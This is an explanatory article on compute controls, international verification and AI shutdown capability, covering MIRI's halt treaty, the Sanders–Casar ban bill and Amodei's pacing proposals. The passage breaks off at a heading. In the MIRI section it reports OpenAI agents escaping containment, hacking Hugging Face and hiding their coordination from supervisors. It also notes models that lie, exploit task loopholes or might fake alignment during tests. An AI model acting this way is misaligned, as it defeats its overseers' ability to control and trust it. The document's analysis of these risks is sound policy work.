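# Compute controls, international verification and the ability to halt AI as safeguards against frontier AI risk

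## What compute controls, verification and shutdown capability are

Compute controls, verification and shutdown capability are three tools that governments could use to limit catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips. Compute controls are rules on who may obtain those chips, in what quantity and for what use. Verification means procedures that let one party check whether another is keeping an agreement. Shutdown capability means the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development or AI systems that are already running. None of the three makes a model better behaved, so they are distinct from technical safety work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. People who worry about the same catastrophes disagree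 sharply over how much weight to give the three tools alongside technical safety work.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list four dangers that a halt to AI development would address. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants such a halt. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intent and people cannot correct or stop them, which at worst ends in human extinction. Misuse means that someone uses AI for catastrophic ends, such as designing a new biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. War could follow from an AI arms race, or from one state's fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Concentration of power means that whoever controls the strongest systems could watch and dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently.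 The tools don't address these dangers equally. A cap on very large training runs helps against a future system that nobody can control, but it does little against a terrorist with a copy of an existing system, and it could itself concentrate power if the wrong people controlled it.

### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. Developers set the weights mainly during pre-training, when they feed the network huge amounts of text, images and other data. Software compares each of the network's predictions with the actual data, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly.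 Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Post-training has usually taken less compute than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to letting models compute for longer when they answer.

Pre-training takes many chips because it requires so many operations. A US order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, the industry's reference chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 7,900 years and 100,000 of them about a month. This is consistent with the *International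 AI Safety Report*, which says pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Those chips have to work as one machine. Each processes part of the data or holds part of the network, and they must constantly exchange results so that all use the same current weights. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers link them with very fast cables into a cluster, normally on one site. Methods for spreading a run over distant sites exist and are improving, and how long training stays concentrated on single sites depends largely on how quickly these methods progress.

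Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power of about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a unit that puts different chips on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts a million Google TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

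Running a finished model, called inference, is far less demanding than training it. Each copy needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to answer at a useful rate, but it does not need to exchange data with other copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that inference requires "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and some current models need fewer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone may download, fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a smaller model, with 284 billion weights, on one server with eight accelerator units of a 2021 design.

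Running one copy of a model takes much less computing power than training it, but running many copies can take a lot. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people runs a great many copies at once, and Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing at some large firms. A developer that uses thousands of copies to help build its next model also needs a lot of computing power. Rules aimed at large clusters can therefore reach the training and mass use of a frontier model, but they will probably miss someone running only a few copies.

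### Why chips are the point of control

Sastry and eighteen colleagues from universities, civil society and industry, including several from OpenAI, wrote the founding statement of this approach. In a companion summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of those industry ties "healthy". Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters because models improve predictably as developers use more of it. The amount used for notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. They also argue that governments can govern compute because it has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack.

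Frontier AI clusters are hard to conceal because they draw so much power and give off so much heat. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, used as an example in 2024, would draw more than 25 megawatts; Colossus 2 draws 1,246, about fifty times as much. Epoch AI has catalogued 99 large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built, without any right to inspect them. Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace about 78 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent, in a search limited to large sites.

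Compute is also excludable. Someone who holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Quantifiability is the simplest of these properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, so regulators can write rules with numerical thresholds. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

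Finally, only a few firms supply compute. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Google also designs its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its stock of them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, around a fifth of the world's AI compute. Ownership is also concentrated. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs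 from such firms. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

All this shows that controls on chips are feasible, but not that they are needed. Most industries get by with rules on how people sell and use a product. Sastry and colleagues argue that such rules come too late for the gravest risks from AI. A regulator cannot find every deployment of a model when one copy needs so little hardware, and thieves may take the weights even if the developer never releases them. Some harms, such as the design of a pathogen, also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. A system could even do serious damage from inside the company that built it, before there is any product to regulate. This reasoning seems sound for a model whose mere existence is dangerous, but much weaker for ordinary harms, where penalties after the fact work tolerably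 well. Sastry and colleagues would themselves reserve compute-based controls for risks that justify acting in advance and leave small-scale computing alone. They also concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires, and that some dangerous specialised models never needed much.

### How the three tools depend on one another

Some compute controls, such as a register of chips or a requirement that cloud companies know their large customers, help a government see who can train a frontier model. Others, such as export bans and subsidies, change who can train one. Hardware that limits how many chips can work together could enforce a rule directly, though it remains largely a proposal.

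Verification has to convince a party that does not trust the other side. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives it three functions: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting a compliant party prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. Methods include human audits, tamper-evident software records, devices in or beside the chips, and whistleblower protection.

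On shutdown capability, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an "Off Switch", the standing capacity to stop AI development worldwide, from a "Halt", the use of that capacity. Someone can support having the Off Switch while doubting that it should be used soon. What it must cover depends on when it is used. Before a dangerous system exists, stopping large training runs may be enough. Afterwards, as Barnett and colleagues point out, the authorities have to control inference, and therefore far smaller amounts of hardware.

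Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model above some size. Koopmanschap and Barten break the enforcement of such a deal into closely linked parts. New chips must go from the factory only to monitored facilities. The states must declare the chips they already own, and inspectors must look for undeclared ones. Inside the facilities, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work show whether the owner is using the chips as claimed. Where these checks leave doubt, the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors confirm that it stays off. As a last resort, someone cuts the power to the whole site.

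Each of these safeguards depends on the others. Shutdown works because supply controls keep the chips in known places. If those controls also prevent any new chip from being diverted, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Verification determines how often a shutdown is needed. If it works well, permitted uses of AI can continue and governments have less reason to refuse the agreement. Otherwise, shutdown is the only assurance left. The present situation is closer to this second case, because international proposals rely on technologies such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed, which according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) do not yet exist "at governance grade".

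*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. As more compute becomes available to a country that cheats, its secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond. Cooperation lasts only while each country's gain from the pause at least covers the cost of monitoring closely enough to discourage cheating. In one worked example, that condition holds until month 18.9, but the figure depends on the example's assumptions and deserves little weight. The mechanism is more robust, and it suggests that inspection alone cannot sustain a pause for long if chip factories run at full speed.

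These safeguards fail if a model's weights escape, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Some near-frontier weights are already public. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the open-weight Kimi K3 very near the frontier at its release. Barnett and colleagues therefore include securing weights and limiting open release among their requirements for a halt. Algorithmic advances can also get around controls on chips. A draft agreement from MIRI, the starting point for *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), would restrict certain research as well as hardware.

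### A primary safeguard or one layer

Much of the disagreement over these tools arises because some people expect a primary safeguard and others expect one layer of protection among several. If a primary safeguard fails, the result is catastrophe. A layer only has to make catastrophe less likely, because other protections are also in place. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this layering of safeguards "defence-in-depth".

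The two roles set very different standards. An export control that stops nine in ten smuggled chips is useful as one layer because it slows rivals and raises their costs, but it may be worthless as the primary safeguard if the remaining chips are enough to train the dangerous system. Layers can also fail together. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail once in a thousand times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if a single cause defeats them all. A leak of a model's weights is such a cause, because it puts the model beyond the reach of training limits, data-centre monitoring and shutdown at the same time. A defence made up of only these three tools therefore offers less protection than three independent layers would.

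There are four competing views on how much to rely on these tools. Advocates of an international halt before superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything of strategic importance) would rely first on shutdown capability, and would use chip controls and inspection to enforce the halt worldwide. Barnett and Scher take this position and call the main alternatives "reckless and dangerous". Those who would slow development while safety research catches up would rely first on verifiable limits on the pace of frontier training, and keep a full stop in reserve. A third group wants one country, usually the United States, to keep its lead and deter its rivals. It would start with export controls and the protection of model weights, and the threat of sabotage would replace much of the inspection used under a treaty. The fourth group puts technical safety work first, together with defences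 such as hardened infrastructure, and treats control over chips as a supplement at most.

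## The case for an international halt before superintelligence

MIRI worked mainly on technical safety from its founding in 2000 until 2023, when it turned towards policy. It now argues that companies are likely to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. It therefore says governments should build the means to stop frontier development everywhere, and should use them before anyone has proved that the next system is dangerous.

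### From unsolved alignment to a worldwide halt

The argument starts with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and that nobody can edit the weights after training to give the model a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the task. Their models still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and answer forbidden requests, despite efforts to stop them. In a more recent example, reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents tried to hide their coordination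 and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

These failures show that developers have only loose control over what training produces, but not that a superintelligent system would wipe people out. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend that stronger claim and rely instead on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI outperforms people at every task. Governments already demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is fair about the stakes but gives the survey estimate too much credit, since nuclear regulators can draw on the failure records of real equipment and the survey collected guesses.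 Still, someone who believed the risk was only 1 per cent could accept the argument, provided that a halt would lower it.

MIRI thinks the AI industry may not get the chance to learn from its accidents, as most industries do, because the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Even a less capable model cannot be recalled once its weights are public.

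The damage from one country's mistake would spread to others, so every country has a stake in what every developer does. Yet no single developer or country can remove the danger by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Advocates of a halt therefore want it to cover the whole world.

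Waiting for clearer evidence before halting is risky, even though a halt would be very expensive. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the evidence may arrive together with the danger. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written in April 2026, adds that there is no guarantee of a "warning shot", meaning a disaster bad enough to unite governments but small enough to survive.

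MIRI recommends that, if a halt is not yet politically possible, work start now on an "Off Switch", a standing capacity to halt AI development, which could take years to build. MIRI's Malo Bourgon made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, and conceded that the political will for a halt does not exist. By contrast, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps that let research continue, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

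### The four trajectories

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the capacity to halt AI development and eventually do so, perhaps for decades. In the "US National Project", the US government races to superintelligence and tries to take control of AI development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies keep making most of the decisions, roughly as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each major risk remains in each scenario.

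| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means that bad values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

Barnett and Scher reject the national project because it races to build a system that nobody knows how to steer, and gives rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds. MIRI expects that even winning would help little, because power would end up with the AI systems, whichever country built them. Light-Touch fails for the same reason and adds another danger, because companies would probably release very capable models openly. Investment in defences would not make up for this if, as Barnett and Scher believe, biological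 weapons are easier to make than to defend against. They also doubt that Light-Touch could last, since governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance. Mutual sabotage might slow everyone down, but it works only while countries can see and reach one another's projects, and it could escalate into war.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison favours a halt, their preferred option, in one respect. The low risks in the first row are for a halt that governments have achieved and can maintain. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but they don't raise any of the ratings to account for it. An attempted halt that the cautious countries observed and the others evaded could be worse than some of the alternatives. Anyone choosing between the four options would need to know how likely each is to work, as well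 as how good it would be if it did.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty of fifteen articles based on the preferred trajectory. Articles I and II commit members never to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised training above the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build it, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

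Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The earlier draft on the book's website gave these powers to a global agency, under a fifteen-seat council that settled most matters by majority vote. The newer arrangement better reflects who holds power in AI, but as long as the council has only two members, each can block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own soil, because Article X requires the council's consensus. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum.

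The central prohibition, in Article IV, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The article also bans post-training, including fine-tuning, above 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving the models they already have. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show its code and data and may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

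These limits are low. The 2023 US executive order required only notice, and only above 10²⁶ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits below the frontier to leave room for algorithms that get more out of the same compute. People could keep using existing models.

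Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move to bigger sites, where their owners would use them remotely.

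Article VI extends the tracking back to the chip factories. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may cap total production. A cap would address the problem in Gan's model that a pause becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join. Article VII provides for checks on what the chips are doing and requires operators to switch them off if inspectors cannot tell.

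### How the limits fit together

The cap on unmonitored clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth attempting. The largest cluster allowed, 16 H100s, performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second if each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated 10¹⁵. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

| Limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
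| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for post-training | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling for any training run | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which lowers the last figure to two years and the first to 7.3 days. Under either set of assumptions, a small hidden cluster is poorly suited to training a new model from scratch. It is much better suited to post-training an existing model beyond the legal limit, which would take six months on the slower assumptions and about ten weeks on the faster ones. Enforcing the limit on post-training therefore depends far more on inspectors and informants than enforcing the limit on new models does.

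Groups could also get around the rules by pooling their clusters. Ten groups with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months if they could train efficiently over the internet. The draft forbids them to link their chips for this purpose and restricts research into methods that would make such training practical.

### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms threaten the whole scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a present-day 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The 16 H100s would then need less than seven months instead of five years, and after four years only about three weeks. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider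 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers distributed training, chip design and chip manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

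Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that the halt would fail without it because steady progress would gradually weaken the limits on compute, and a single discovery could do so suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach very different from current methods might need few specialised chips.

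Restricting research as well as compute seems right, since people will find ways around a halt that limits compute alone, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the research rules. The paper cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments. It also cites US export rules on encryption, an awkward precedent because the government failed to contain the RSA method. The paper acknowledges that these precedents show that such measures are politically feasible, not that they would work.

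The paper's main reason for optimism is that few people can do this research. By its count, the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It concedes that a small team working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. A larger difficulty, which has grown since the paper was written, is the use of AI in the research itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

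If AI systems do more of the research, a government learns less by tracking researchers. It has to monitor inference to know what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid most of this monitoring by acting early. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone, which is partly why their draft treaty lets people keep running old models. A treaty signed now would need stricter rules on how existing models are used.

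### Enforcement and the way out

Under Article XI, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII authorises cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. Members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, and the attacker must announce its purpose and stop once the threat has gone. These powers make the plan more similar to the sabotage trajectory than MIRI's ranking of the four trajectories might suggest. The main difference is that members would agree in advance on what justifies an attack.

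Article XV allows a country to leave with twelve months' notice, but first it must surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. These terms are deliberately harsh. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

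The treaty has no end date, and many people who would accept a pause of a few years might refuse one that could last for decades. The paper argues that an open-ended halt is needed because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and governments would also need time to prepare for mass unemployment and concentrated power. AI systems probably could not shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves, the paper argues, because systems capable enough to help might not be safe to rely on. It adds that leaders could always end a long halt early. But under Article XIV any amendment needs the council's consensus, so a country that wanted the limits relaxed could remain bound by them for as long as another council member refused.

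It is also unclear what would count as success. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. Researchers would have to judge those methods without being able to test them on a superintelligence, and MIRI itself warns that an advanced model might only pretend to be aligned during testing. The decision would then rest largely on expert agreement, and experts now disagree widely. A halt could therefore outlast the danger, or end because governments had lost patience. Scher and colleagues foresee one such case, in which leaders must weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

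Because governments are not ready to sign, the proposal also outlines a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by issuing joint declarations and exchanging information, then notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods, and only later adopt the full limits.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version of the idea in the US Congress in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. This definition is much broader than MIRI's because it includes systems that are only as capable as people. Individuals who broke the ban could go to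 prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Unlike MIRI's halt, the pause would have a clear condition for ending, but that condition could be met without any progress on alignment.

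The strictest part of the bill may be its list of six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the abilities to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors' own press release attributes some of these traits to current models. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing products, and it would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection is strong. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the ban on precursor traits, unlike the pause, does not lapse when the department opens. The ban's effect would depend largely on how far developers could remove forbidden abilities from their models, which the sponsors' summary envisages them doing under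 the department's supervision.

MIRI itself estimates that a halt in one country would gain only about six months. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but the domestic pause could begin before either was in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that critics, some of them in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Casar responded that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry that foreign developers would carry on. MIRI thinks a domestic pause could have some use as leverage for a global one, if the United States is confident that its rivals' systems are not yet dangerous. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy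 group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. He thought it might attract Republican votes. It would target the step that most worries Scher and colleagues, whose treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. The new bill's drafters would still have to decide how much automation to allow. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

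## The case for slowing development while safety research catches up

Some of the people who build frontier models also fear recursive self-improvement, but they ask for more time rather than a ban. They think technical safety work can make AI safe as long as capabilities do not outpace it. Governance would support that work by slowing capability gains when safety research falls behind. Under this approach, which supporters call pacing, training continues but more slowly.

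### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

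The signatories want governments involved because competition discourages any one company from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing keeps a company from falling behind if its rivals race and puts it ahead if they slow, so each company races even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed.

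The letter had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff. Senior people signed at higher rates, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. SpaceX was notably absent.

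The letter does not say when to slow down, by how much or who should decide, and its signatories disagree about all three. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether slowing will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. MIRI's Nate Soares complained of "softpedaling" and doubted that security measures or oversight would help once recursive self-improvement was properly under way. Mowshowitz replies that the letter is deliberately ambiguous because a blunter text would have lost signatures. That is probably right, but the ambiguity makes the letter weak evidence that insiders want a slowdown now, though it is still good evidence that many of them think one may become necessary.

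### Why Amodei changed his mind

Six weeks later, Amodei did call for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does more and more of the work of building AI. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company already wanted AI developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

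The volume of code is a poor measure of progress, because a company can write a lot of code to little effect. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is more useful, though imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. The evidence therefore firmly supports Amodei on the direction of the change, but less so on its size.

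His other reason is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not show how he arrived at the timing or the cost.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay sets out a three-step plan, though the steps need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments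 would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping export controls on chips.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned part of the plan into five principles for US legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, sets out what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
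- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed third parties test the models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the company, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits before it uses a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** a model that crosses a capability threshold cannot go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

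States could pass stricter laws. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the federal rules.

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used models for years for routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data, and he sees no danger in that. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He therefore proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait.

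The wait would limit how many times a year a company could repeat the cycle of self-improvement, in which each new model helps build the next. The company could complete at most four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. The limit would matter most if new generations would otherwise follow one another within weeks, the runaway Amodei fears.

Enforcement would be awkward because somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which work counts as improving the next one. Lorica also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. An engineer who uses a new model to fix a fault in the training software for safety reasons might also make the next model better. To detect this, inspectors would have to see what employees ask the model to do, since counting chips would not reveal it. That is why the plan depends so heavily on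 evaluators inside the companies.

### Why he rejects a general pause

Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He also believes careful developers can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop building it if he no longer believed this.

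MIRI's draft treaty is meant to address the worry about authoritarian states by including China. Amodei doubts that such a deal is feasible, but his own third step also needs China's cooperation. A speed limit may also be harder to verify abroad than a halt, because permitted and forbidden research can run on the same machines. Amodei's case against a pause therefore rests largely on the belief that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

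Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who cannot see the edge should stop rather than just slow down. The comparison is fair only if nobody can see the danger coming. Amodei's pacing approach assumes that evaluators can, but the evidence casts some doubt on this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

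### Voluntary steps and proposed law

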